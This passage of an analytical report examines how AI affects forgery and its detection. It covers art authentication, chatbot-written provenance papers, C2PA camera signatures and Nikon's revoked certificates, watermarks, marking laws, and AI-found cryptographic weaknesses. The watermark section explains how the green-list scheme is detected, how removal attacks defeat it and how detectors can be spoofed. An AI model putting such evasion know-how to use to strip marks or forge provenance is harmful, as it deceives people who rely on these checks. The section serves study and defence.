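Laboratory tests can't show how many criminals try these attacks or which ones they prefer. Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, provides some evidence from actual use. In October 2024 it began offering identity checks under NIST's guidelines, at a level where the evidence may include a passport or driving licence and a selfie. By May 2025 it had received an alert about suspicious accounts that had passed this check. Cruz Cain reports that the service's anti-fraud team investigated all of them and found signs of fraud. The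 team expected attempts to become much more sophisticated and concluded that the service needed another layer of verification.

This shows that fraudsters got past a check that complied with official guidelines, but not how often the check failed or whether they used AI. Stolen personal details, which can be used without an image generator, had already played a large part in identity fraud against American pandemic relief programmes.

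Agencies can replace a compromised document or cancel a digital key, as the Bank of Canada replaced its banknotes once copiers could reproduce them, but nobody can give a customer a new face or voice. Public photographs and recordings will remain useful to impostors for years, while the tools for imitating faces and voices improve. A biometric check therefore has to establish that the face or voice is physically present, rather than rely on its appearance or sound being secret.

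For the highest level of assurance, NIST's 2017 guidelines require a trained representative to verify the applicant, either in person or in a supervised remote session. Meeting in person rules out injection because the representative sees the applicant directly rather than through the applicant's phone, but the applicant has to travel and the agency has to staff an office.

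## Laboratory studies and case reports: paintings and their paperwork

Unlike a bank that checks a customer's passport through a phone, someone buying a painting can handle the object, look at its back and send a thread of the canvas to a laboratory. But paintings also come with papers, such as invoices and certificates, and AI makes those far easier to forge than the painting.

The Center for Art Law's *New Tools for Old Problems* lists three traditional supports for an attribution, which is a judgement about who made a work: connoisseurship, the trained eye of someone who has studied the artist for years; scientific analysis of the materials; and provenance, a documented chain of owners leading back to the artist.

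AI affects connoisseurship, material analysis and provenance checks differently. Connoisseurship is largely content inspection, and companies now sell software that attempts it from a photograph. Material analysis is physical examination, which image generators affect much less. A provenance check should be a record look-up, but the seller often supplies the papers. Unless the buyer compares them with an archive, the check is only content inspection, and chatbots are good at producing documents that pass it.

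Human experts have also become less willing to give firm opinions. Chambers' *Art and Cultural Property Law 2026* (2026) explains that they almost always qualify their opinions carefully, because an owner who dislikes a firm one may sue. Shaila Gray, writing for the Center for Art Law, notes that the estates of Andy Warhol and Jean-Michel Basquiat both closed their authentication boards in 2012 after legal trouble. This leaves owners looking elsewhere for an answer.

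### Dating canvas and paint

Plants take in carbon from the air, including a little of a radioactive form called carbon-14. Once a plant dies, its carbon-14 decays at a constant rate, so a laboratory can estimate the harvest date of the cotton or flax in a canvas. Nuclear weapons tests made much more precise dating possible by roughly doubling the carbon-14 in the atmosphere within about ten years. The level peaked in 1963–65 and has fallen since. A canvas with more carbon-14 than the air held before the tests must come from plants that died after 1955.

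Caforio, Fedi and colleagues (2014), in *Discovering forgeries of modern art by the 14C Bomb Peak*, used this marker on a painting in the Peggy Guggenheim Collection in Venice. Guggenheim had bought it in the late 1960s as a 1913 work by the French painter Fernand Léger, but a critic questioned its authenticity in the 1970s. Analysts compared it with an undisputed Léger from the same series. The questioned painting was on cotton instead of linen and had a different white pigment, but all its pigments were available in 1913. Because a painter can change materials, these differences did not establish whether it was a forgery.

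The team then took about a square centimetre of spare canvas from the back. Its carbon-14 level matched plants cut in 1959, 1962 or 1979–80, and Guggenheim already owned the painting by the last of these dates. Léger had died in 1955, so he can't have painted it.

A pigment can rule out a date in the same way if it first went into production after the artist supposedly used it. *Uncovering modern paint forgeries by radiocarbon dating* (Hendriks and colleagues, 2019) calls such material anachronisms the most conclusive criterion for detecting fakes.

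A forger who finds an old canvas can defeat a test of the canvas alone. Robert Trotter admitted at his trial that in 1985 he had painted a picture signed "Sarah Honn" and dated 1866. ETH Zurich's *Exposing modern forgers* (2019) describes how Hendriks's team tested a canvas fibre and a speck of paint from the picture, the paint weighing less than 200 micrograms. The canvas was consistent with a 19th-century date. But even a forger with old pigment needs fresh oil to bind it, and the oil in this paint came from seeds harvested in 1958–61 or 1983–89.

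### Why a test refutes more easily than it proves

Material that is too new rules out a painting's claimed date. Material of the right age is consistent with a genuine work, but also with a copy by the artist's pupil or a modern fake on old canvas. Suppose half the doubtful paintings a laboratory tests are genuine, and that all the genuine ones and 40% of the others pass. Then a painting that fails is not genuine, while one that passes has a 71% chance of being genuine, up from 50% before the test.

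Radiocarbon dates are often too broad to help much. In *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art*, Lopatka writes that Trotter's canvas could have come from any time between the late 1600s and the mid-1900s, because carbon-14 levels varied so much before 1950. Painters also store canvas before using it, and Brock, Eastaugh and colleagues (2018), in *Bomb-pulse radiocarbon dating of modern paintings on canvas*, cite a gap of several years between the harvest of the canvas fibre and the finished picture. When a painting fails the test, that result is only as reliable as the sample. Lopatka warns that layers of varnish or later conservation work can blur it.

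The test destroys a little of the painting, and Caforio's team needed a particle accelerator to count the carbon-14 atoms. ETH Zurich calls its own paint test extremely time-consuming, with several "complex and costly steps", and doubts that it will become routine. A suitable spot to sample is also hard to find.

For an expensive work, the test may still cost far less than a mistake. Two American insurers have gone to court to avoid paying a $19.7 million claim over more than two dozen forged Basquiats, which the FBI seized from the Orlando Museum of Art. In Citywealth's *Provenance, Policy Wording and Fraud* (2025), the lawyer Jonathan Freiman advises buyers of sufficiently expensive works to commission forensic and provenance reviews immediately after the purchase, while the seller will probably still take the work back. Few buyers would commission such reviews for a watercolour worth a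 few thousand dollars.

### Teaching software to recognise a painter

Art Recognition, a Swiss company, has built models for more than 200 artists. Holland's *Masterpiece or cheap copy?* describes the process. Staff collect photographs of works that scholars accept as the artist's, and of similar works that scholars don't accept, such as pupils' copies, known forgeries and AI-generated imitations. They cut the photographs into small squares so that the software learns from brushwork as well as composition. Training takes up to a week and analysing a painting another day or two, but researching the two sets takes longest.

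The peer-reviewed paper *Art Authentication with Vision Transformers* (Schaerf, 2023) reported that a vision transformer was more than 85% accurate at distinguishing Vincent van Gogh's paintings from imitations.

A shortage of known forgeries limits this approach, and image generators may help by supplying more. Ostmeyer, Schaerf and colleagues tested this idea in *Synthetic images aid the recognition of human-made art forgeries* (2023). The team, some of whom worked for Art Recognition, used 126 genuine van Goghs, 212 paintings by similar artists and 19 forgeries, and added 30 or 60 AI-generated images in the style of van Gogh to the training material. In each of ten rounds, they held back about a sixth of the images for testing. The table gives the share of human-made forgeries that the larger of their two networks detected.

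| AI images added to training | Training included human forgeries | Training included none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 27% |
| From StyleGAN3 | 84% | 34% |
| From Stable Diffusion | 87% | 66% |
| From both | 74% | 60% |

The network recognised 94% to 97% of genuine van Goghs throughout, so the increase in forgeries caught didn't come simply from rejecting more pictures. But the exact gain is uncertain, because each round tested only about three forgeries and adding both kinds of AI image worked less well than adding Stable Diffusion's alone.

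All 19 forgeries also came from two sources, the dealer Otto Wacker and the painter John Myatt. A network trained on some of Myatt's fakes has an advantage in detecting his others. The right-hand column is probably a better guide to how the networks would perform on a forger nobody has caught yet, and in that column even the best network missed a third of the fakes.

The same network initially classified nearly 99% of Stable Diffusion's van Gogh imitations as genuine. After the team added some such images to its training data, it detected 96%. These were digital files, so a forger would still have to turn one into a convincing 19th-century object to sell it as a van Gogh.

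For less famous artists, there are even fewer paintings to train on. *Enhancing Authorship Attribution with Synthetic Paintings* (Loures, Hosken and colleagues, 2026) studied seven British painters of the late 18th and early 19th centuries, using 7 to 25 pictures by each and keeping back one per artist for testing. Adding AI-generated images to the training data raised accuracy for the hardest artist, John Hoppner, from 72% to 75%. Models trained and tested only on AI images were more than 95% accurate for every artist, but models trained on AI images and tested on real paintings scored as low as 65%.

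### An 86% Caravaggio

In September 2025 Art Recognition announced an 85.7% probability that a version of *The Lute Player* was by Caravaggio. The Irish Times' *AI analysis finds €81,000 painting dismissed as copy is a work of Caravaggio* (2025) noted that only a few dozen of his works survive. There are three versions of this composition. Scholars agree that the one in the Hermitage Museum in St Petersburg is genuine. The one in the Wildenstein Collection has had powerful supporters, above all Keith Christiansen, a former curator at the Metropolitan Museum in New York. The third, which Art Recognition analysed, once hung at Badminton House in England. Sotheby's sold it for £71,000 in 2001 as the work of someone in Caravaggio's circle.

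Art Recognition's software favoured the Badminton picture and gave the Wildenstein one only 38%. Sotheby's told Hyperallergic that it saw no reason to doubt its own attribution (*AI Company Says It Has Outsmarted Caravaggio Experts*). Christiansen wrote in 2007 that no modern scholar would ever entertain the idea that the Badminton picture was a Caravaggio. In *Caravaggio gets the AI Treatment*, Busiakiewicz (2025) points out that the picture's owner, the art historian Clovis Whitfield, chose to take it to Art Recognition. Whitfield argues that it matches a biographer's description from 1642, including the dewdrops on the flowers.

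In an article for Artnet News, the company's head describes the output as the probability that a work falls into the "authentic" class. If this is a probability in the ordinary sense, about 86 of every 100 pictures that score 86% should be genuine. Checking this requires many pictures of known authorship that weren't used to train the software. Only a few dozen Caravaggios exist, so there can't be many left for the check.

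Even a score that passed such a check would be right only for a particular mix of genuine and other works. Suppose 85.7% is correct when half the pictures are genuine. The score then amounts to odds of six to one in the painting's favour, and what those odds are worth depends on the base rate:

| Share of comparable pictures that are genuine | Chance that this one is genuine |
|---|---|
| 50% | 86% |
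| 10% | 40% |
| 1% | 6% |

Nobody agrees on which row applies. Art Recognition itself writes in *Caravaggio's Lute Player* that Caravaggio painted few pictures but "inspired thousands", which points to the bottom of the table. But the Badminton picture isn't a random old painting, and anyone persuaded by Whitfield's archival work would start from a much higher row.

The labels are also uncertain, because the software learns from what scholars have accepted and rejected, including any mistakes they have made. It may also have trouble with good copies. The Badminton picture shares its marble table and flowers with the Hermitage version, while the Wildenstein painting has a different table setting. If the undisputed Hermitage picture was in the training set, as seems likely, the Badminton one could have scored well partly because it repeats that composition, whoever painted it.

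Carina Popovici, who runs Art Recognition, has several answers to such criticism. She told Holland that art historians build the training sets and include works very close to the artist's own, so that the software has to learn to tell Caravaggio from an imitator. She also tested paintings by the forger Wolfgang Beltracchi, who had fooled many experts, and "everything came out as fake". In Oslo, conventional research supported the company's view that a disputed van Gogh was genuine. For *The Lute Player*, the company calls its analysis a "tie breaker" that agrees with Whitfield's archival and technical evidence.

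Those points are reasonable, but the Beltracchi test covers only missed fakes, not how often the software rejects genuine works. Agreement with Whitfield means more if the two kinds of evidence are independent, which they probably are to some extent because the software doesn't use archives. But many of the company's customers are owners hoping to sell, who have little reason to publicise a disappointing score, so the verdicts that reach the newspapers may be more favourable than the verdicts as a whole.

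The art historian Sharon Hecker's main complaint is that outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the company's models and data. A dispute over another painting, the de Brécy Tondo, shows why that matters. Researchers at the University of Bradford used face recognition to conclude that it was "undoubtedly" by the same artist as Raphael's Sistine Madonna, while Art Recognition found an 85% chance that it wasn't by Raphael. Art Recognition's *Raphael* attributes much of the difference to the choice of training examples, and the company later published its own training set. The Center for Art Law's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication* (2025) asks every developer to disclose its methods, model designs and data sources.

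Hecker accepts that AI could flag a painting for conventional research, which seems to be about as much as the present evidence supports. The market may rely on AI more heavily for cheap works that nobody will pay to have tested in a laboratory. In late 2024 a Swiss auction house used the company's analysis to help sell three pictures. One was a watercolour that sold for 15,000 Swiss francs, although Popovici says there was little other evidence for its authenticity.

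### Certificates from a chatbot

In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that insurers and valuers were receiving AI-written paperwork for works of art. Olivia Eccleston of the insurance broker Marsh said chatbots were helping fraudsters forge invoices, provenance documents and certificates of authenticity (Fakti, *Fraudsters are using AI to generate art authenticity documents*, 2025). Filippo Guerini-Maraldi of the broker Howden said people used to steal or forge the letterheads of reputable institutions, and that AI makes the fake documents more realistic. Harry Smith of the valuers Gurr Johns told the newspaper that a fraudster no longer has to invent a professor to vouch for a painting (ArtDependence, *Frauders use AI to make Fake Art seem Real*, 2025).

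In one case, a claimant supported an insurance claim for a collection of decorative paintings with dozens of valuation certificates, which looked convincing until the adjuster noticed that every painting had the same description. Wilkins, in *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art*, instead attributes the discovery to clues in the files' metadata, and adds that the adjuster concluded that the whole collection was fake. A more careful claimant might have avoided either mistake. Grace Best-Devereux, an adjuster at Sedgwick, told the *Financial Times* that she might soon be unable to tell from the text alone that a document needed investigating.

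Some of the false papers came from people who weren't trying to deceive anyone. ForkLog's *AI Utilised for Forging Art Documentation* describes owners who asked a chatbot about their pictures and believed the references it invented. Angelina Giovani, a provenance researcher, explained that a chatbot given enough information will guess at an answer. Whether the owner knew the papers were false matters in court, because fraud generally requires that knowledge, but it matters less to a buyer, who ends up with a false history in both cases. Looking up the exhibition or sale that a document mentions would expose both deliberate and accidental inventions.

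These accounts include no count of cases, so they can't show how common such papers are. They also come from people who sell insurance, valuations and research, and who gain business when collectors worry about fakes.

### Two cases without AI

Andrew Crowley tried to sell three supposedly ancient Greek figures and an Anatolian statuette through Sotheby's, with invoices dated 1976 to show that his grandfather had bought them. The auction house noticed inconsistencies and called the police in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. *Man jailed as Sotheby's due diligence foils antiquities fraud* (Pryor, 2026) reports that investigators found the invoices had been printed with technology unavailable in the 1970s, in a typeface from 2001. *The Art Newspaper* also found no John Crowley registered in 1976 at the address on the invoice. In May 2026, a court sentenced Crowley to two years in prison,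 although the judge apparently accepted that he believed the objects were ancient.

The printing showed that these papers were fake, much as the canvas showed that the Léger was. A chatbot can write a more plausible invoice, but one meant to pass as 50 years old would still be newly printed.

In the 1980s and 1990s, John Drewe sold Myatt's imitations of artists such as Alberto Giacometti and Ben Nicholson. He also tampered with documents in the archives of the Tate, the British national museum of modern art, to support the paintings' invented histories. Buyers who consulted the archive could then find false confirmation there. A chatbot doesn't provide the archive access this tampering required, or the willingness to risk being caught.

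### The weaker half of the evidence

Old paintings were already harder to forge than their paperwork, and AI has so far widened that gap. Forging an old painting well still takes skill and suitable materials, while forging its papers now takes very little of either. The gap may narrow, since Gray reports that engineers and robotics companies already make very accurate painted reproductions to train detectors, although robots, like human forgers, still have to work with new paint.

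Provenance documents matter most when laboratory tests can't establish whether a painting is authentic, as with a 17th-century copy of a 17th-century painting. They also matter for works too cheap to test, which is probably where forgers gain most from AI. Digitally signed records could protect the provenance of new works, but they can't supply missing provenance for old ones.

Nobody knows how often forgers succeed. Bort and Metzgar (2025), in *Art valuers must be diligent given risk of forgeries*, write that some experts think a conclusive count of forgeries is impossible. Respected museums and galleries probably bought over a thousand fakes by the painter Elmyr de Hory. Like the banknote counts, case reports cover only forgeries that were eventually detected. They therefore over-represent obvious mistakes, such as a typeface from the wrong century or the same description on every certificate,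 and miss well-made fakes with well-made papers, which may still be hanging in museums under the wrong name.

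## Audits of systems in use: signed provenance records and watermarks

A camera can attach a signed record to a photograph at the moment someone takes it, but it is too late to give a painting from 1890 a record signed on the day it was finished. Camera makers, software companies and news organisations have built a system to create these records for photographs. The checker then looks for evidence that a picture is genuine instead of signs that it is fake.

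Adam Rose, a fellow at the Stanford-based Starling Lab, which researches data integrity, argued for this change in an article for Poynter (2026). When Donald Trump posted a photograph of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, journalists weren't sure whether it was real, and *The New York Times* found AI detectors of little help. A signed record from the camera would have given them something else to check.

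The simplest record is a digest, the short code that software calculates from a file before signing it. Researchers were publishing digests in the *Times*'s classified advertisements by 1995. If a photograph's digest appears in a newspaper from 2009, the photograph existed by then, long before modern image generators. But the digest doesn't identify the photographer, and brightening the picture even slightly changes the digest.

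### One photograph's record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard that deals with both problems. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, notes that people often use "C2PA" interchangeably with "Content Credentials", the name for the records themselves.

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. The camera calculates a digest of the image, puts it in a record with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a secret key. According to C2PA, the camera can do this offline because the key is already on the device. The record is usually stored inside the image file.

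An editor then crops and brightens the picture, so the camera's digest no longer matches it. The editing program adds a second record, which lists the changes and includes the camera's version as an "ingredient", and signs it with a different key. Every later edit in a program that supports the standard adds another record. A reader's software can then work backwards through the chain:

| Check | What it establishes |
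|---|---|
| Compare the digest with the file | Whether anyone has changed the file since the last signature |
| Test the signature with the public key | Whether the matching secret key signed this record |
| Follow the certificates to a trusted authority | Whether the key belongs to an approved product |
| Look up cancelled certificates | Whether the issuer still vouches for the key |
| Repeat for each ingredient | What the picture was before each edit |

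The third check matters because anyone can make their own certificate and use it to produce a mathematically valid signature (SoftwareSeni, *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026*). C2PA therefore keeps a list of authorities that may issue certificates, and they may issue them only to products that have passed its assessment. A separate list covers services that certify when a file was signed (C2PA, 2025).

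As with a signed receipt, a valid signature on a photo of a flooded street proves only that a particular key signed the data and that they haven't changed since. It doesn't prove that the street flooded, because the photographer could have taken the picture on a film set or given a real flood the wrong date in the caption. An AI-generated picture can also carry a valid record, which should identify it as AI-generated. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* similarly notes that the C2PA standard isn't meant to determine directly whether content is trustworthy.

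A screenshot has no record, because it is a new file. According to imgkey's *C2PA overview*, the standard therefore also lets a checker find the stored record through a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance. These looser links survive moderate changes to the picture, so they can't show that it is unaltered. The checker still has to compare it with the original.

Provenance records can also reveal too much. Rose warns that a phone's serial number could expose a whistleblower, and he wants users to be able to withhold such details. But a record with most of its details removed gives a checker less to test.

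### The certificates Nikon withdrew

In September 2025 a photographer who uses the name Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign a picture containing material the camera hadn't photographed. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that Nikon suspended its authenticity service on 5 September. Nikon later said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

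Revoking the certificates did not stop the false signatures. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that online checking tools still accepted pictures from cameras whose certificates Nikon had revoked. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, C2PA's software could check for revoked certificates, but the standard procedure didn't include that step, and Nikon couldn't change it.

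The camera signed whatever its software gave it, and a flaw in that software let it sign false pictures without anyone breaking the cryptography or stealing a key. A central bank that withdraws a banknote can rely on shops and banks to refuse it, but Nikon could not rely on the people checking its pictures to respect the revocation. Revocation also penalised honest photographers, because anyone who respected it would reject their genuine pictures along with the false ones.

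A certified signing time can limit that damage when a key is compromised on a known date, because the checker can still trust signatures made earlier. It would have helped less in Nikon's case, since the flaw may have been in the camera's software from the start. imgkey's *C2PA adoption status*, a weak, anonymous source, reports that Nikon restored the service with corrected software in late 2025.

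### Cameras, phones and platforms

The same site lists Leica, Sony, Canon, Nikon and Fujifilm cameras that supported the standard in mid-2026. Most are expensive models, support varies within each brand, and some owners have to turn the feature on. Samsung's Galaxy S25 and Google's Pixel 10 phones also support it, and the Pixel adds a record to ordinary photographs as well as AI-edited ones. OpenAI and Adobe attach records to pictures from their image generators.

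Industry-wide totals are less informative. C2PA wrote in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of Content Credentials. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026* describes a similar figure as the membership of an associated industry group, which organisations can join without passing any test. C2PA's public list of products that have passed its assessment is a better guide to working support. SoftwareSeni found a wide gap between the list and the membership figure early in 2026.

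A provenance record helps viewers only if it reaches them. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Its report, *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, found that only YouTube told viewers the video wasn't real, and that they had to open the description to find out. The same month Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated items on several large platforms and found that the platforms correctly labeled about 30% of them.

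These tests used AI-made items, so they don't directly measure what happens to a news photographer's record. They are also more than a year old, and a platform can change its software quickly. But they test the whole system, including steps that the standard's designers don't control. Rose likewise wrote in 2026 that few devices or platforms had fully integrated any such standard, and that email and messaging programs may be unable to display a picture's record even when it has one.

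### When a missing record means something

Rose expects the absence of a record to make people sceptical once records are normal. How normal they need to be is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose 1% of the pictures that reach a newspaper are fake, and that no fake has a valid camera record. The chance that a picture without a record is fake then depends on how many genuine pictures have one:

| Genuine pictures that arrive with a record | Chance that a picture without one is fake |
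|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

Even if nine genuine pictures in ten arrived with a record, an editor who rejected every picture without one would turn away about ten genuine pictures for every fake. The table also counts only records that are still attached when the picture arrives. If 90% of cameras signed their pictures but platforms removed half of the records, only 45% of genuine pictures would arrive with one, and a missing record would be almost no evidence that a picture was fake.

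A signed provenance record is useful even while few pictures have one. A photographer who expects people to dispute a picture can take it with a camera that signs it, which makes it harder for a politician to dismiss the picture as AI-generated. The people least likely to own one of these cameras, such as a passer-by with an old phone, will have to rely on other evidence for years.

### How software finds a watermark

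A watermark is a pattern that identifies AI output rather than genuine items. Because it is part of the picture or text itself, it can survive copying that removes an attached provenance record.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described one of the best-known methods of watermarking text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before choosing each word, the AI system uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into a "green" group and a "red" one, then slightly favours green words. The division changes from word to word, so readers don't notice a pattern. A checker with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

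If the groups are equal in size, about half the words in unmarked text will be green by chance. A 200-word passage would have about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 200 × ½ × ½). A passage with 140 green words is nearly six standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked passages of that length would reach that count and cause a false alarm. Fourteen green words in a 20-word passage is the same proportion, but about 6% of unmarked passages that short would have at least that many.

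A watermark in effect increases the total variation distance between a generator's output and human writing, much as a security feature makes genuine banknotes easier to distinguish from forgeries. Only someone with the key or access to a checking service can use this difference. Watermarking also requires some freedom in the choice of words. An AI system reciting a famous poem has almost no room to favour the watermark's green words without misquoting the poem.

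Google's SynthID is probably the most widely used image watermarking system, and it also covers text, audio and video. Google said in November 2025 that it had marked more than 20 billion items. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) tested the text version on nearly 20 million responses from the Gemini chatbot and found no meaningful difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers.

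The figure of twenty billion doesn't measure what share of AI-made items carry a mark. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately.

### What the 2023 impossibility result assumes

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a watermark as "strong" if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the item. The paper proves that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible.

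The watermark-removal attack assumes that the attacker can tell whether an altered picture or answer is still as good as the original. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from one good item to almost any other good item of the same kind.

If a detector has few false positives, it can flag only a small share of the possible good answers to a request. An attacker who changes an answer enough while keeping it good will therefore probably end up with one that isn't flagged. The attacker doesn't need the secret key, knowledge of how the watermark works, or a generator as good as the one that made the original. The team removed several existing text and image watermarks with only a small loss of quality.

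The assumptions are plausible for a school essay, since there are many good essays on any subject and another AI system can judge them. They are less plausible for someone who needs one exact image, because a different picture, even a good one, would not meet that need. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to meet as AI improves, because better systems will be better judges of quality.

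The result doesn't rule out watermarks that survive ordinary compression and cropping, and it doesn't imply that removal is always easy. Many people who misuse AI won't try to remove a watermark. An employee who asks a popular chatbot for a fake receipt may not know that the image has one, and an expenses system that checked for it could catch the employee with very few false alarms.

A more careful forger can choose a generator that adds no mark. Many open models, which anyone can download and run, add none, and people who run a model on their own computer control whether it adds one. Suppose again that 1% of items are fake, and that a detector recognises 80% of the fakes by their marks and never flags a genuine item. The chance that an unflagged item is fake falls from 1% to about 0.2%. That helps an insurer with thousands of routine claims, but most of the remaining fakes will come from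 people who took precautions.

Watermark detectors can also wrongly attribute human writing to an AI system. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an attacker could cause this error by closely imitating some text watermarks. If someone did this to a genuine document, its opponents could cite the detector to dismiss it as a fake.

### What the law requires

Legislators have started to require marks, and California also requires platforms to preserve and display them:

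| Date | Place | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | European Union | Companies that provide AI generators must mark text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must put hidden marks in images, audio and video, and offer a free detection tool |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms must show users the provenance data in files and must not knowingly remove them; sites that host AI models must not knowingly offer ones that add no mark |
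| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders must let users add provenance data |

The European duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires marks to be effective and reliable as far as technically feasible. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. People and businesses that publish deepfakes must also disclose that AI made them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to comply, so the deadline for older systems may be later than the one in the table.

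California postponed the first duties under its law from January to August 2026 when it added the others. The law doesn't cover text. The 2027 rule for platforms addresses the failure that *The Washington Post* found, so repeating the newspaper's test next year would be a good way to see whether the law works.

The rule for hosting sites is meant to address open models. It can make unmarked generators harder to find, but it can't remove copies people have already downloaded. Marking laws will therefore probably affect ordinary users and large companies more than committed forgers.

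### Short keys and broken schemes

Content Credentials, passport chips and signed receipts all depend on signatures that nobody can forge without the key. In 2026, AI systems found several weaknesses in such schemes, some far more serious than others.

RSA, one of the oldest schemes still in use, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Anyone can work out by hand that 3,233 is 53 × 61, but a 1024-bit RSA key uses a number of about 309 digits, and a 2048-bit key uses one of about 617.

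Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found two weaknesses in the use of 1024-bit RSA keys. One makes signatures easier to forge, and the other makes a key's primes easier to find. For more than a decade, security agencies had been telling people to abandon keys of this length, so the main risk is to old equipment that nobody has updated.

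*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle processors to factor an 896-bit RSA number, breaking a record set 16 days earlier. But longer numbers are much harder to factor. By NIST's usual estimates, breaking a 1024-bit key takes about 2^80 steps and breaking a 2048-bit key takes about 2^112, roughly four billion times as many.

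*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) cites reporting that no laboratory had publicly demonstrated a break of 2048-bit RSA. But TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a forgery technique that is practical against 1024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some settings.

HAWK, the proposed signature scheme that Claude helped to attack in July, had a design flaw. Birch (2026) writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that human experts had studied the scheme for two years before Claude found the weakness in about 60 hours of largely independent work. For the smallest test version, the attack cut the number of steps needed to recover a secret key from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from NIST's selection process.

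### The December warnings

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are more serious, because they affect cryptography already in use. Researchers at the two companies found them separately. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing bugs won't remove them. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

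They haven't named the schemes involved, but two days earlier Google had announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will stop trusting website certificates if any authority in the chain above them uses a type of key called P-256 (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). P-256 belongs to a family of signature schemes based on elliptic curves, which use different mathematics from RSA.

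Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, notes that Google didn't explain why it had singled out P-256. The timing has encouraged speculation, but nobody has published an attack on P-256. In its advice, the US National Security Agency accepts two larger curves in the same family for now, but not P-256. This could reflect a weakness in P-256 or ordinary caution about smaller keys.

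Websites can adapt fairly quickly. According to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026), about one in four current web certificates depends on a P-256 authority, but nearly all of these will expire before Chrome's deadline anyway. Most site owners will get a suitable replacement without doing anything.

Other systems will take longer. In *Where else does P-256 live?*, Hurst (2026) counted the top-level certificates in several of them and found P-256 in 16 of the 19 for the system that American phone companies use to sign caller ID, and in 21 of the 24 unexpired ones for mobile driving licences. Phone companies can't change their keys until every company that receives calls can check the new kind of signature. C2PA's standard has also allowed P-256 from the beginning, and a camera may stay in use for ten years or more.

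If someone learned to forge one type of signature, old photographs would become harder to verify as well as new ones. A forger in 2030 could make a picture, date it 2025 and sign it with a 2025 camera's key. To guard against this, archives can have their existing files timestamped by a service that uses a stronger signature scheme, before the old one fails. Printing a digest of the files in a newspaper would also work, as long as the method for calculating digests remained secure.

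### Should laboratories slow down?

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of the field, supports being careful about disclosure but opposes slowing this research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people trust a scheme because it has survived many attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies.

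Goldwasser also discusses research that Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of post-quantum cryptography. The attack it describes applies only to certain kinds of lattice and would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

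HAWK supports her case, since early testing removed a weak scheme before it could do harm. Her case is harder to make for schemes already built into phones and driving licences, because a discovery there creates a risk as soon as it leaks, while replacement takes years. Slowing research would help only if rivals also slowed down or were far behind, and outsiders can't easily tell whether either is true. Anthropic and OpenAI have followed her recommendation on disclosure by telling the US government, restricting access to the findings and keeping their methods secret.

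A forger who can steal a key needs none of these mathematical advances. In July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that hackers had obtained one of its signing keys and used it to forge the digital passes that let people into their email. They reached accounts at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. A longer key or a post-quantum scheme would not have helped, because the forged passes were signed with a real key. The remedy was to cancel the key and make sure every system checking signatures stopped accepting it, the step that failed with Nikon's cameras.

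## Case reports and fraud counts: receipts, insurance claims and court evidence

Few cameras and phones attach a signed provenance record to their pictures, so businesses that accept photographs of receipts, cheques or damaged cars usually have to judge them without one. Debevoise wrote in January 2026 that recent models, such as Google's Gemini 3, could fabricate pictures of these kinds.

### Counting fake receipts

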